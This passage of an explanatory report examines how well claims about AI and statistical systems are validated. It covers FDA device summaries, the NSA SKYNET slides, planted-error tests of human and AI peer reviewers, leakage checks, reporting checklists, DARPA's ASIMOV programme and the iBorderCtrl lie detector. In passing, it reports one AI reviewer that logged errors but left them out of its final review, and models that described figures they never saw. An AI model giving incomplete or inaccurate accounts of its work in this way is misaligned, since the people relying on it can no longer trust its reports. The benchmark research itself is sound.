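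Windecker and colleagues read the FDA's public summaries for 903 devices authorised up to August 2024. The summaries reported a clinical performance study for 505 devices (56%), stated that there had been none for 218 (24%), and did not specify for the rest. They described only 41 of the 505 studies as prospective, meaning researchers planned them before collecting the data, and 12 as randomised. Fewer than a third of the 505 studies gave separate results for men and women.

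An earlier survey, *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated* (Chouffani El Fassi et al., 2024), found no published validation data for 226 of 521 devices (43%) authorised up to 2022. In the newer survey, 44% of devices had no reported clinical study. The two surveys counted different things, so their figures cannot be used to judge whether validation has improved.

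The FDA says that every device on its list has met the requirements for sale, including a focused review of its safety and effectiveness. Its reviewers see more than the public summaries contain, so a device without a published study may still have good evidence, but doctors and patients have no way to check it. Raji and colleagues say the FDA has largely relied on companies' own tests, using limited data collected in the past.

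Records from after authorisation show some of what those tests missed. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) reports 182 recalls involving 60 of 950 devices, with about 43% of the recalls coming within a year of authorisation. Devices without reported clinical validation accounted for many of the recalls. This doesn't prove that better validation would have prevented them, since widely sold devices have more users who might report a fault, and companies differ in how readily they recall a product. Recalls can also miss errors like the one in the health algorithm, where the software worked as its makers intended.

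### The SKYNET slides

The public may have no records of a secret system unless someone leaks them. In 2015, the news site The Intercept published US National Security Agency (NSA) slides about its SKYNET programme. The programme used mobile phone data from Pakistan, such as travel patterns and calls, to look for al-Qaeda couriers. Grothoff and Porup examined the slides in a 2016 Ars Technica article, *The NSA's SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people*.

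The programme scored about 55 million phone users with a random forest. The NSA had only seven known couriers to train and test it on, and 100,000 randomly chosen phone users whom it treated as innocent. The analysts trained the model on six couriers and checked whether it could find the seventh. With the threshold set so that the model missed half the couriers, it wrongly flagged 0.18% of the other users. A later version wrongly flagged 0.008%.

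Among 55 million people, those rates mean about 99,000 and 4,400 false alarms. If there were 1,000 real couriers, the better version would find 500, and about one alarm in ten would be correct. These figures are very uncertain. A rate of 0.008% in a sample of 100,000 is only eight people, so the number of false alarms nationwide could be anywhere from about 1,900 to 8,700. The miss rate is even less certain because it was estimated from only seven couriers. If the model had found four of them, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 18% to 90%.

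Patrick Ball, a statistician who works on human rights cases, told Ars Technica that seven people were too few to train or test such a model. He added that if the agency had used the same records for both, its estimate of the model's performance would be "ridiculously optimistic". The slides describe holding back one courier at a time, but it isn't clear whether the agency also used different ordinary phone users for training and testing.

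Grothoff and Porup also objected that the seven couriers belonged to a connected group, while the 100,000 other people were a small random sample of the population and mostly had no links to one another. The model could have learned to recognise people who know each other, which would make the test much easier than the real task.

The slides also contain one result from real use. The person with the highest score was Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's Islamabad bureau chief, who had interviewed Osama bin Laden. The slides label him a member of al-Qaeda, which he denied. A reporter who travels to meet militants may well move and make calls like a courier, so the phone data was a weak proxy for what the agency wanted to know.

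In a Guardian reply, *Has a rampaging AI algorithm really killed thousands in Pakistan?* (2016), Martin Robbins disputed the headline's suggestion that SKYNET led to thousands of deaths. He pointed out that US drone strikes in Pakistan began in 2004, years before the slides, and that the slides are about finding couriers, not choosing whom to kill. There appears to be no official account of how the agency used the scores. The slides are good evidence that the model was poorly tested, but they cannot show what happened to the people it flagged.

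### How failures come to light

These five cases are well known partly because something unusual, such as a leak or a lawsuit, brought them to light, so they are a poor guide to how often systems fail. Larger collections have the same problem. Raji and colleagues drew on a database of more than 800 AI incidents and controversies, compiled with the help of journalists, and found 283 between 2012 and 2021 in which the technology itself had failed. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from the database because it doesn't count the systems that worked.

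Court cases are also a selective record. Several of the 15 US actions that Chien and colleagues examined ended in settlements, which can change how a company behaves but usually leave no ruling on whether the technical evidence was good enough. The reasoning in *Bridges* is useful partly because there is so little comparable reasoning.

Outside researchers rarely get the access that Obermeyer's team had. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) reports that auditors with no contract with a company often struggle to get the information they need and may face retaliation for what they publish. Auditors paid by the company have better access but less independence. The review covered 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022 and work by journalists, regulators, law firms and others. It found that only some audits led to a concrete change such as a redesign or a recall.

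## Experiments on whether reviewers find the errors

The papers on civil war, premature birth and suicidal thoughts all passed peer review, in which other researchers read a manuscript and advise the editor. Experimenters can measure how much reviewers miss by planting errors in a manuscript and counting how many the reviewers mention.

The number of errors found means little without the false alarms, because a reviewer who flags everything will find every error. Some experimenters report the share of sound items that were flagged (100% minus the specificity), and others report the share of flags that were wrong (100% minus the precision). These two figures can differ greatly when flawed items are rare, as in the railway station example. Several of the experiments below report neither figure.

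### Human reviewers

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, sent the same three papers to 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a general medical journal. The team had put nine major and five minor methodological errors into each paper. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third.

The error reviewers noticed most often was biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper spotted it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not reject it. The experiment's main outcomes were the quality of the reviews and the errors found, so it does not show how often reviewers objected to something sound.

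*The Peer Review Process* reports an older experiment with a similar result. In 1998, Godlee, Gale and Martyn put eight errors into a paper, and no reviewer found more than five.

### Training and checklists

Schroter's team also tested training by randomly assigning reviewers to a face-to-face course, a self-taught package or no training. Training made little difference. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* (2023), which summarises ten randomised trials, reports a small gain from one trial with 418 reviewers, in which trained reviewers found 3.25 of nine errors and untrained reviewers found 2.7. Cochrane has low confidence in this result.

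Reminders seem to have less effect. *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* describes two trials in which some reviewers received an email listing the ten most important and poorly reported items on a standard checklist. Across the 421 manuscripts, the share of items that authors reported adequately was two percentage points higher with the reminders (95% interval from two points lower to six points higher). This measures only indirectly what reviewers noticed, since authors can ignore a reviewer's request.

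A more demanding checklist had a much larger effect. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* (Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues, 2019) gave 119 manuscripts about medical trials to 119 junior researchers who had never reviewed one. After a short online course, each used a web tool that asked whether the manuscript included specific details, such as how the assignment of patients was concealed, and told them to compare the trial's main outcome with the one registered in advance. Experienced reviewers assessed the same manuscripts to provide the right answers, and the study compared the juniors' answers with the comments from the journals' own reviewers.

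| | Juniors with the tool | Usual peer review |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete items flagged | 86% | 20% |
| Complete items flagged (false alarms) | 39% | 23% |
| Changed main outcomes flagged | 61% | 11% |
| Unchanged main outcomes flagged (false alarms) | 23% | 2% |

The journals' reviewers raised concerns about complete items slightly more often than about incomplete ones, so their comments did not indicate what was missing. They may have noticed gaps that they thought too minor to mention, whereas the tool required an answer on every point. Some of the juniors' false alarms arose because the tool counted an item as incomplete if any detail was missing, while the experienced reviewers did so only if the gap would hinder later research.

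This is good evidence that inexperienced people can find missing information if they have to look for each item. It does not show that they could find a faulty analysis, because the tool's questions covered only whether the manuscript reported certain things and whether its main outcome had changed.

### Two language models that missed most errors

Some conferences have begun to try language models as reviewers. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 papers submitted to the 2026 edition of ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Each paper still contained evidence that contradicted the planted error. One edit changed a sentence saying that the team had trained on "distinct splits with no overlap" to "we train and evaluate on the same split", but the experimental set-up section still described separate splits.

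When Alharbi asked two models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, for an ordinary review, they found 12.1% of the errors. Adding one instruction to verify the paper's statements against its results, tables and figures raised this to 22.2%. Both models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them, and neither was among the strongest models of late 2026.

The two models' results varied widely by type of error. With the ordinary instructions and no figures, Pixtral-Large caught 67% of invalid statistical claims, such as calling a result significant with a p-value of 0.08, and 36% of numbers that contradicted the results. Qwen caught 28% of the invalid claims and 1% of the contradictory numbers. Neither model caught any of the trends whose direction Alharbi had reversed.

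Alharbi does not give a false alarm rate, but the models' reviews were unreliable in other ways. When the models had no access to the figures, half of their reviews described figures anyway. The models also gave papers average scores between 7.0 and 8.1 out of 10, even for the group that human reviewers had scored at 3.4.

The planted sentence about splits is also unlike most real leakage because it states the fault explicitly and contradicts another part of the paper. A careful reader can see that something is wrong without special knowledge. A team that leaks data by accident will usually describe its method consistently, because it believes the description.

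*ProReviewer* (2026) reports a smaller test on 115 papers, each with one planted error. The best system's reviews mentioned 27% of the errors. It had recorded some of the others in its working log but left them out of the final review. Because every paper contained an error, the test did not measure false alarms on sound papers.

### Twelve reviewer systems and 357 errors

Stronger models do far better. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors were of four types:

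- **Citations:** a paper misstates what a source found.
- **Numbers:** figures in the text do not agree or do not add up.
- **Mathematics:** an equation has the wrong sign or operator.
- **General:** the abstract contradicts the results, for example, or the methods do not match them.

The twelve systems included three leading models, each tested with a one-sentence prompt and, separately, with 978 lines of instructions. The table shows some of the results for the machine learning papers. Its last column gives the share of flags on unaltered copies that the judges considered clearly false.

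| System | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All errors | False flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, long instructions | 58% | 91% | 91% | 84% | 81% | 13.0% |
| SKEPTHICAL | 53% | 91% | 78% | 84% | 77% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.5, one sentence | 29% | 80% | 78% | 69% | 64% | 9.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one sentence | 0% | 4% | 11% | 29% | 11% | 3.5% |

Gemini's low rate of false flags shows why both figures are necessary. With the short prompt, it rarely flagged anything in the mathematics or numbers, so it made few false flags but also found few errors. Long instructions raised its detection rate to 51%. Two small open-weight models that other teams had trained to review papers found less than 3% of the errors and had the highest rates of false flags.

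The false flags were concentrated in mathematics. Across the stronger systems, 67% of the mathematics flags on unaltered machine learning papers were false, compared with 3% of the general flags. An editor could therefore take a flag about a contradiction fairly seriously but would need to check a flag about an equation.

Zubeldia and colleagues also developed SKEPTHICAL, which combines models from three companies with programs that check calculations. Their benchmark used SKEPTHICAL's own mathematics module to judge the mathematical errors that every system flagged, which may have favoured SKEPTHICAL. Language models judged most of the other results, and the human check covered only one paper.

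On the astrophysics papers, SKEPTHICAL found 71% of all errors, and 2.8% of its flags were false. GPT-5.5 with the long instructions found 61%, with 3.4% false. Most of the gap came from citation errors, of which SKEPTHICAL caught 47% and no other system caught more than 27%. SKEPTHICAL has to open each cited paper, whereas Claude Code, a coding agent with the same access to papers, never downloaded one. Opening the sources gave no clear advantage on the machine learning papers, probably because the models' training had already covered that literature.

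The benchmark covers errors that someone can point to in the text. It does not cover missing controls or inadequate experiments, so a system that scored 81% could still fail to detect that a paper's evidence is too weak for its conclusion.

### Errors of omission

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, partly by deleting sentences. The best system, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, found 71, and the worst, a commercial review tool, found 30. All the systems together found 93.

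The seven errors that every system missed were all deletions. In one paper, Litvak removed the statements about which measures the researchers had used and whether they had registered their plans in advance, and no system flagged the omission. Without those statements, a reader cannot tell whether the researchers tried many measures and reported only the ones that worked.

Litvak did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, and nobody checked whether the comments that did not match a planted error were correct. Systems that found more errors also tended to make more comments, so part of their advantage may come from commenting more.

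A benchmark's detection rates also depend on how hard its errors are. The errors in Litvak's first set were so easy that the models found nearly all of them, so he replaced it with a harder set. The 71% is therefore good for comparing systems on these papers, but it is not an estimate of the share of real errors those systems would find.

### Errors in papers that had already passed review

Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, looked for existing errors in published papers instead of planting them. They ran a GPT-5-based checker on 2,500 papers from two leading AI conferences and a journal, and it flagged an average of 4.7 errors per paper. For papers at NeurIPS, one of the conferences, the average rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025.

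Members of the team examined 316 of the checker's flags and confirmed 263, so about 17% were false alarms. They also planted 90 errors in their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them. If both rates held for all 2,500 papers, the average paper would contain about 6.5 errors. This is a rough estimate, because real errors may be easier or harder to find than planted ones.

Most of the errors were minor, and 54% were in mathematics or formulas. The team told the checker not to comment on experimental design, so it could flag a table that did not add up but pass over a model tested on the same patients it was trained on. The study is evidence that reviewers miss many small mistakes, but it provides little evidence about whether they miss leakage.

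Real errors may also be much harder for models to find than planted ones. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) cites a 2025 benchmark that Son and colleagues built from errors serious enough for a published correction. No model found more than 21.1% of these errors, and no more than 6.1% of any model's flags matched a known error. Those models are now old, and some of the unmatched flags may have been real errors that nobody had reported.

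### Reading the code and logs

Kapoor and Narayanan found the errors in the civil war papers by examining the code and data. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested how much this kind of access helps a language model find errors. They used projects by "AI scientist" systems, programs that carry out a whole study and write the paper. These systems log every step, which human researchers seldom do.

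For each of four faults, the team assembled 200 projects, half with the fault and half without. A model then judged each project twice, first from the paper alone and then from the paper, code and logs.

| Fault | Paper alone: found | Paper alone: false alarms | With code and logs: found | With code and logs: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy test data sets | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
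| Leakage | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misleading choice of measure | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Reporting only the best results | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 47% | 44% | 78% | 30% |

When given only the paper, the model was more likely to report leakage in a sound project than in a faulty one. The experiment's design made this failure likely, because the paper may have contained no trace of the leakage. To create a leaky project, the team changed the code so that the training data included the test data, then altered the logs to match. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that checking code can reveal leakage that is not visible in the paper, but weak evidence of how often real papers contain clues.

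The false alarms would also be a burden in practice. About 79% of the model's leakage alarms were correct in the test, where half of the projects had leakage. If only one project in ten had leakage, about 30% of the alarms would be correct. The alarms could still help in choosing which projects a person should examine, but rejecting papers because of them would be unfair. The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, is now outdated, and a newer one might do better.

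Newer models still raise false alarms about code. Dong gave a current model 81 faulty and 150 correct pieces of scientific code. It flagged 88% of the faulty pieces and 69% of the correct ones at least once in eight readings. Each piece was one step of a larger problem, and the model often flagged a piece for not solving the whole problem. When Dong reworded the task to focus on the step, keeping the same code and model, false alarms fell to 36% and detections to 73%.

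### Tracing numbers to their source

Some checks need no judgement. Dong tested a program that requires a report to give the file and line each number came from, and then checks that the number matches its source. Dong started with 74 correct pieces of scientific code, each with a results file, a log and a short report, and made a faulty copy of each. In 49 copies the files disagreed, for example because the report gave a different number from the log. In the other 25, Dong wrote the same wrong number into all the files.

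| | Program that traces numbers | Language model, four readings |
|---|---|---|
| Files disagree (49) | 49 flagged | no separate test |
| Same wrong number everywhere (25) | 0 flagged | 23 flagged |
| Clean copies (74) | 0 flagged | 12 flagged |

The program checks only whether numbers agree, so it could not find an error when the same wrong number appeared everywhere. The model usually found these errors by calculating the value from the code. In one case, it calculated 1 where the report gave 1,000. Of its 23 detections, 21 were sound and two relied on faulty calculations. The model has no separate score for the first group because it had already seen the program's findings.

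The model raised 12 flags on copies that were supposed to be clean. Dong judged that eight of these pointed to real defects and four were mistakes. An experimenter who has not checked the clean cases carefully can therefore overestimate the false alarm rate.

The 25 consistent errors are more worrying for compliance claims. If a team tests a hiring tool on its own training data, the log, the results file and the paper will all show the same inflated score. A program that traces numbers would miss the error. The model might find it by reading the code, but Dong's examples were small enough for the model to recalculate by hand.

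Models also have trouble with faults spread across many rows of data. In a separate test, Dong gave the same model 140 faulty tables and 140 clean ones. It flagged 65 of the faulty tables, but none of the 20 with duplicated rows, and it also flagged four clean tables. Duplicates are one of the eight types of leakage, and a short program can search for exact copies. Automatic checks written from the tables' documentation flagged 92 faulty tables and no clean ones. Together, the checks and the model flagged 112.

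### One known leak

In a more encouraging experiment, Varga gave six models from different companies the published paper on the drone study, which probably had the same six people in its training and test data. All six flagged the test as not independent of the training data. This shows that a model can sometimes detect leakage without the code.

Varga's experiment does not show how often models can detect data leakage, because it used one paper with a known problem and no sound paper for comparison. The prompt also asked whether the procedure was "free from data leakage" and told the models to look at the learning curves and the table of errors. A model that answered "no" to that question for every paper would have had the same perfect score. In the experiment by Luo and colleagues, a model that read only the papers reported leakage in 56% of the sound projects.

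The six models' agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem, because all six received the same paper and the same leading question. Their training data may also have included criticism of the 2021 study.

Some of the models' reasoning was also too confident. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stated as fact that the researchers had split the data by frame, although the paper does not specify this. GPT-5.2 listed the room's background and lighting as possible leaks, but the gesture classifier received only the positions of body joints. A better experiment would give models a mix of papers with data leaks and sound papers, ask for an ordinary review, and count both right and wrong objections.

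### What text, code and legal knowledge can reveal

A careful reader can find some serious errors from the text alone, including contradictions, impossible scores, missing base rates and the use of the wrong kind of data. Medvedeva and McBride needed only the papers' descriptions of their data to rule out most studies that claimed to predict court decisions. Models are now good at finding contradictions, but people and models tend to overlook missing information unless asked about it specifically.

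Reviewers need the code or the data to find other errors, like those in the civil war studies. If they have the code, someone still has to compare it with the paper. Dong cites work by Baumgärtner and Gurevych in which the best models found 46.7% of real discrepancies between papers and their code. If the labels are incomplete for one group, as in the hospital records example, reviewers can't tell from either the paper or the code.

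A reviewer who does not know the law may miss a misstatement of it, even one in plain view. If a paper infers from the four-fifths rule that a hiring tool complies with US discrimination law, the ratio and the code may both be correct, so only a reviewer who knows the rule's legal status will object. Reviewers also need the current version of a law. A model trained before July 2026 would miss that month's changes to the AI Act unless it looked them up, and the astrophysics results suggest that it might not look them up unless the system forces it to.

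No experiment appears to have tested whether reviewers, human or automated, notice an unsupported legal claim. None of the studies above describes planting one. The most similar planted errors are a group of Alharbi's that turned a modest statement, such as "performs comparably to prior methods", into a claim to outperform all prior methods. But that claim conflicts with results elsewhere in the same paper, while an unsupported legal claim may conflict only with a statute that the paper does not quote. Zubeldia and colleagues planted citation errors, which are similar to misquoting a law but involved scientific sources.

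An experiment on whether reviewers notice unsupported legal claims would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could prepare two versions of each paper with identical methods and results. One version would say that a tool selected men and women at similar rates in the sample, and the other would say that the tool complies with equality law. Lawyers would first have to confirm that the evidence supports only the narrower claim. Each reviewer would then read one version without being told to look for legal problems. Objections to the broader claim would count as detections, and objections to the narrower one as false alarms.

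## What reviewers and funders can require

Reviewers find more gaps when they have to answer a specific question about each item, as the junior researchers did in the experiment by Chauvin and colleagues. Several groups have written such questions for machine learning papers. Because funders decide whether a team gets paid, they can ask for more than journals can.

### Checklists for machine learning papers

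Kapoor and Narayanan published a template called a *model info sheet* with their survey of leakage. Authors use it to explain how they kept training and test data apart, why each feature is legitimate, and why the test cases represent the population the claim covers. A question about missing values might have exposed the error in the 2016 civil war article, if the team had described that step accurately. But the sheet deals only with leakage, so it would not lead anyone to ask whether the cost of care is a good proxy for the need for it. Readers also can't verify the answers without the code and data.

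The *REFORMS* checklist covers a whole study in 32 questions. Those on leakage cover the separation of training and test data, duplicates and related cases, and features. Others require authors to define the outcome they predict and justify their measures, so that any proxy is at least stated in writing. For rare cases, the most useful questions concern sample size, the distribution of outcomes and uncertainty. The answers would show when an accuracy of 99% came from a test with only 20 true cases. An appendix lists past reporting failures, including a review by Lundberg and colleagues in which readers could confidently identify the population a claim covered in only 9 of 32 sociology papers.

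In medical research, TRIPOD+AI (2024) lists what authors should report about a prediction model, and PROBAST+AI (2025) helps reviewers judge whether a study's design or analysis could have distorted the result. A team that oversamples its data before splitting it, as in the studies of premature birth, can satisfy TRIPOD+AI's reporting item on class imbalance by describing exactly what it did, but a reviewer using PROBAST+AI should still rate the analysis as being at high risk of bias. TRIPOD+AI also lists results in key subgroups, so a reviewer who follows it would object to a claim of equal treatment that cites only overall accuracy.

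The checklist question most relevant to compliance claims comes from NeurIPS, the machine learning conference. The first item on its checklist for authors is whether the claims in the abstract and introduction match the paper's contributions and scope. Under the guidance, authors may mention a goal they haven't reached if they make that clear. They could therefore write that they hope to build a system that complies with the GDPR, but they would need to support a claim that their system already does. However, authors answer the question themselves, and none of these checklists appears to ask them to set out what the law requires.

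The Minimum Privacy Claim Standard proposed by Zhao and colleagues asks for three things from authors who use synthetic data to support a privacy claim:

1. **Threat model:** who the attacker is and what the attacker might infer.
2. **Scope:** which risks the claim covers and which it does not.
3. **Evidence:** at least one of differential privacy with a stated ε, an attack test, or a breakdown of the risk to different kinds of records.

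Neither a distance test nor a security certificate would count as evidence. Zhao and colleagues compared seven commercial tools and list one whose only verification was two security certificates. Such certificates cover how a company handles data, but not what its synthetic records reveal.

The standard sets no threshold, so a model with an ε of 10, a very weak guarantee, could meet it. Some researchers would ask for even less and think clear disclosure is enough. Zhao and colleagues agree that disclosure helps, but argue that it can't show how much a method reduces each risk.

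### Whether checklists change anything

Authors often follow a checklist only in part. Navarro and colleagues also compared the 152 medical articles in their review with the original 2015 TRIPOD checklist. According to the *REFORMS* appendix, 98% of the articles reported where their data came from, but only 29% explained how they had handled missing values, which is the item that would help a reader find leakage.

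Recommendations can still improve reporting. The same appendix describes a review of education research by Peugh and Enders, who could detect missing data in 16% of studies from 1999 and 42% of those from 2003. They attribute the rise to better reporting after an American Psychological Association task force recommended it. Missing data was probably just as common in the earlier studies, but readers could detect it less often.

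Nobody appears to have measured whether model info sheets, REFORMS, PROBAST+AI or the privacy standard reduce the number of unsupported claims in published papers. The reminders that journals emailed to reviewers had little or no effect.

Critics object that authors will give the required answers and change nothing else. NeurIPS requires statements that fill its papers with privacy language, which supports this objection. Zhao and colleagues add that NeurIPS and two other leading conferences tell authors to handle data responsibly and obey the law, but don't tell them how to support a privacy claim.

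Questions that need a number are harder to answer without doing the work. Authors can say yes to "Did you test on enough rare cases?" without checking. They have to count cases to answer "How many true cases were in the test set, and how many did the model miss?", and a false answer gives the editor something specific to correct later.

### Conditions that funders can attach

A funder can pay an independent body to collect the test data and keep them from the developers. The developers hand over a finished program, and the body runs it and returns the score. The developers then can't train on the test cases or use them to choose features. The body should also limit the number of attempts, because the best of many can score well by luck. Even with a secret test set, the score will be misleading if the set contains only 20 people whom the law protects, or if its labels miss more illness in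 one group than in another.

Funders can also make the release of code and data a condition of payment. Voluntary promises are unreliable. According to the *REFORMS* appendix, Gabelica and colleagues examined 1,792 biomedical papers whose authors had pledged to share data on request, and 93% of those authors did not share it. The release has to include every step of the analysis. In the study of brain scans and suicidal thoughts, the code for choosing the features was missing, so Verstynen and Körding couldn't pinpoint the source of the error.

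Someone has to look for leakage directly, because running a team's code again will produce the same inflated score. A funder could therefore pay a second team to re-analyze the work before anyone announces that a system complies with a rule. For the brain scan study, a few months of a specialist's time would have cost a small fraction of the grant that its findings helped to win.

Legal review works best before the research starts. If a team plans to record only selection rates in a hiring study, a lawyer can tell them to also collect evidence on the employer's justification and possible alternatives. If the lawyer sees the study only after it is finished, the team may have to weaken its claim of compliance.

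No controlled study appears to have compared projects with and without these conditions. The case for them comes from the errors they would block.

### What DARPA asked for in its ASIMOV programme

ASIMOV is a programme to develop benchmarks for the ethics of autonomous weapons, and it does not fund the weapons themselves. According to DARPA's *ASIMOV* page, an advisory group on ethical, legal and societal implications will guide the teams throughout.

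DARPA's call for proposals, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), set out two 12-month phases. Teams had to break down the Defense Department's five AI principles into things they could measure, build a simulator, and use it to score existing targeting software in increasingly difficult situations. Later scenarios might include perfidy, such as an enemy faking surrender in order to attack.

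The call included several of the conditions a careful funder would want. Teams had to test their benchmarks on software whose workings others could inspect. A government team would evaluate the benchmarks independently and might collect field data to compare with the simulations. The advisory group would comment on how teams broke down the values, and on the scenarios and results. The call does not mention the group having power to reject a benchmark.

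DARPA set targets for three properties of a benchmark:

- **Coverage** is the share of situations that the benchmark can score. The target was 80% in the first phase and 95% in the second.
- **Repeatability** is how often the benchmark gives the correct level when conditions change slightly. The target was 68%, then 95%.
- **Compactness** is how far a team can cut the number of inputs while keeping 90% of the first phase's coverage. DARPA left this target open.

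A benchmark could meet all three targets without measuring lawful conduct. Although DARPA defines repeatability by the "correct" level, its worked example counts how many of 50 similar scenarios receive the same score. A benchmark that never took civilians into account would do well by this measure. The compactness target could make a benchmark worse at detecting rare failures, because a team could drop a tenth of the situations it had covered, including those with surrendering soldiers. The government team and the advisory group could object, but the targets would not require them to.

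In December 2024, DARPA (2024) announced contracts with seven organisations, including the weapons makers Lockheed Martin and RTX, and promised that the work would be public. The programme manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible".

The New Republic reported that DARPA had allotted $5 million to the programme for 2024 and $22 million for 2025. A philosopher from a rejected team objected that RTX would help define the ethics of weapons it was going to make. Rebecca Crootof, a law professor and visiting scholar at DARPA, defended the research as a way to find out whether a computer can capture ethics at all.

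Staff from two of the seven organisations helped write relevant papers. One is REBAR, the drone benchmark in which a failed test can raise the score. The other, by Akay and colleagues at the University of New South Wales, acknowledges Defense Department funding but does not name ASIMOV. That paper takes good measures of ethical conduct as given, although they are much of what the programme set out to find. It leaves indicators of proportionality for future work. The advisory group's reviews and the government team's results do not appear to be public. DARPA made the programme subject to a guide on controlled information, which may limit what the teams can release.

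### The iBorderCtrl lie detector

iBorderCtrl was a research project to speed up checks on travellers at the EU's land borders, with a €4.5 million grant from the EU. Before a trip, travellers would answer questions from an animated border guard while software looked for signs of lying in their faces. The project included pilots in Hungary, Greece and Latvia.

*Intelligent Deception Detection through Machine Based Interviewing* (O'Shea, Crockett and colleagues, 2018) tested the lie detector on 32 volunteers, although its abstract says 30. Each volunteer packed a suitcase and answered 13 questions. Fifteen told the truth, and the other 17 had a false identity and a forbidden item, such as soap powder that stood for drugs. The software divided the videos into one-second pieces and recorded 38 features of each, such as eye movements. This produced 86,586 examples, all from the same 32 people.

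O'Shea and colleagues' model was about 97% accurate when parts of the same person's interview were in both the training and test data. They also held back one truthful and one deceptive person at a time, for nine pairs, and average accuracy fell to 76% for the truthful people and 74% for the deceptive ones. They reported both tests and explained that the first model had learned some characteristics of the people it was tested on.

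A reviewer could therefore see the leakage in the paper itself. The remaining result of about 75% is weak because the test was small. Accuracy for individual liars ranged from 10% to 100%. If the nine liars were a random sample, the 95% interval for their average would run from roughly 47% to 100%, so the model might have done no better than guessing. The paper's hypothesis was that the system could beat chance, but the paper contains no significance test. Only one of the nine truthful people was a woman, and the model was right about her 38% of the time. A test with one truthful woman can neither establish nor rule out a bias against women.

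The proxy was also weak. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik (2019), in *The politics of deceptive borders*, describe a chain of assumptions from facial movements to anxiety, from anxiety to lying, and from lying to illegal entry. They found no sign in the project's public documents that earlier research supported the chain. They also calculated that if 50 of every 1,000 travellers lied, a system with the reported accuracy would correctly flag about 37 liars and wrongly flag about 232 honest people, so only 14% of its alarms would be correct. A border guard would question the flagged travellers further, so an alarm alone would not keep anyone out.

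O'Shea and colleagues called their results "promising" and wrote that the experiment followed "an approved ethical process". Volunteers received an information sheet, signed consent forms and had a debriefing. These steps protect the people in an experiment, but they don't show whether results from nine pairs of volunteers are enough evidence for a trial at a real border.

The project also had an ethics adviser, but the public could not read the adviser's conclusions. Patrick Breyer, a German digital rights activist who later joined the European Parliament, asked the EU's Research Executive Agency for documents about the project. According to the General Court of the European Union's *EuG Sitzungsbericht* (2021), a report prepared for the hearing, the agency released some in January 2019 but withheld the adviser's first report, which the agency said contained an ethical and legal assessment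 of the project's tools and methods.

Breyer sued, and the General Court ruled that the agency had failed to assess several of his requests properly, according to *EU*, a statement by the free-expression group ARTICLE 19. The group was nevertheless disappointed with the decision. Breyer appealed, and the EU Court of Justice gave its judgment on 7 September 2023, according to *Breyer Case*, a summary by the law firm De Bandt.

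Patrick Breyer writes in *Breyer's lawsuit forces EU to publish secret AI surveillance research* that the case led to the release of many documents in full or in part, but that the court allowed redactions of material on whether the technology was lawful and ethical. By his account, the court also held that a project's results are not automatically trade secrets and that the public can seek documents while a project is still running. Breyer says the released passages prove that everyone involved knew using the lie detector would be illegal. This is his own reading as the plaintiff, and the redactions make it hard to check.

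A funder could avoid this dispute by requiring two documents from the ethics adviser at the start. One, for publication, would give the legal and ethical conclusions and the size of the test. The other would contain the technical details that a company may have good reason to protect.

### One invented claim, reviewed in order

The procedure below is the author's synthesis of these checks, and nobody has tested it. It uses an invented abstract:

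> We present ClaimGuard, which selects housing benefit claims for fraud investigation. It is 97% accurate on past claims from one city. It flags claimants born abroad at the same rate as other claimants and therefore complies with EU law against ethnic discrimination.

The reviewer first checks the legal rule. The EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000 covers social protection and housing, so the authors have probably chosen the right area of law, but they need to name the directive and specify which prohibition they mean. The relevant one is indirect discrimination, which also depends on whether the city can justify its practice.

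The target is unjustified disadvantage to people of a particular ethnic origin, such as an investigation that delays the money an honest claimant needs for rent.

ClaimGuard uses country of birth as a proxy for ethnic origin and recorded fraud as a proxy for actual fraud. But the EU Court of Justice held in *Jyske Finans* (2017) that country of birth alone does not establish a person's ethnic origin. And if investigators checked some neighbourhoods more than others, they would have found a larger share of the fraud there. The reviewer asks for a random sample of claims that investigators have checked in full.

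The reviewer next asks for a new test on later claims from households that are not in the training data. In the invented methods section, 2,000 of the 10,000 claims were chosen at random for the test. Many households renew their claims every year, so the same household can be in both the training and test sets.

The reviewer then counts the rare cases. Of the 2,000 test claims, 60 have recorded fraud, and the model flags 60 claims in total.

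| | Born abroad | Other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Claims in the test | 400 | 1,600 |
| Claims flagged | 12 (3%) | 48 (3%) |
| Flagged claims with recorded fraud | 2 | 28 |
| Claims without recorded fraud | 394 | 1,546 |
| Of these, wrongly flagged | 10 (2.5%) | 20 (1.3%) |

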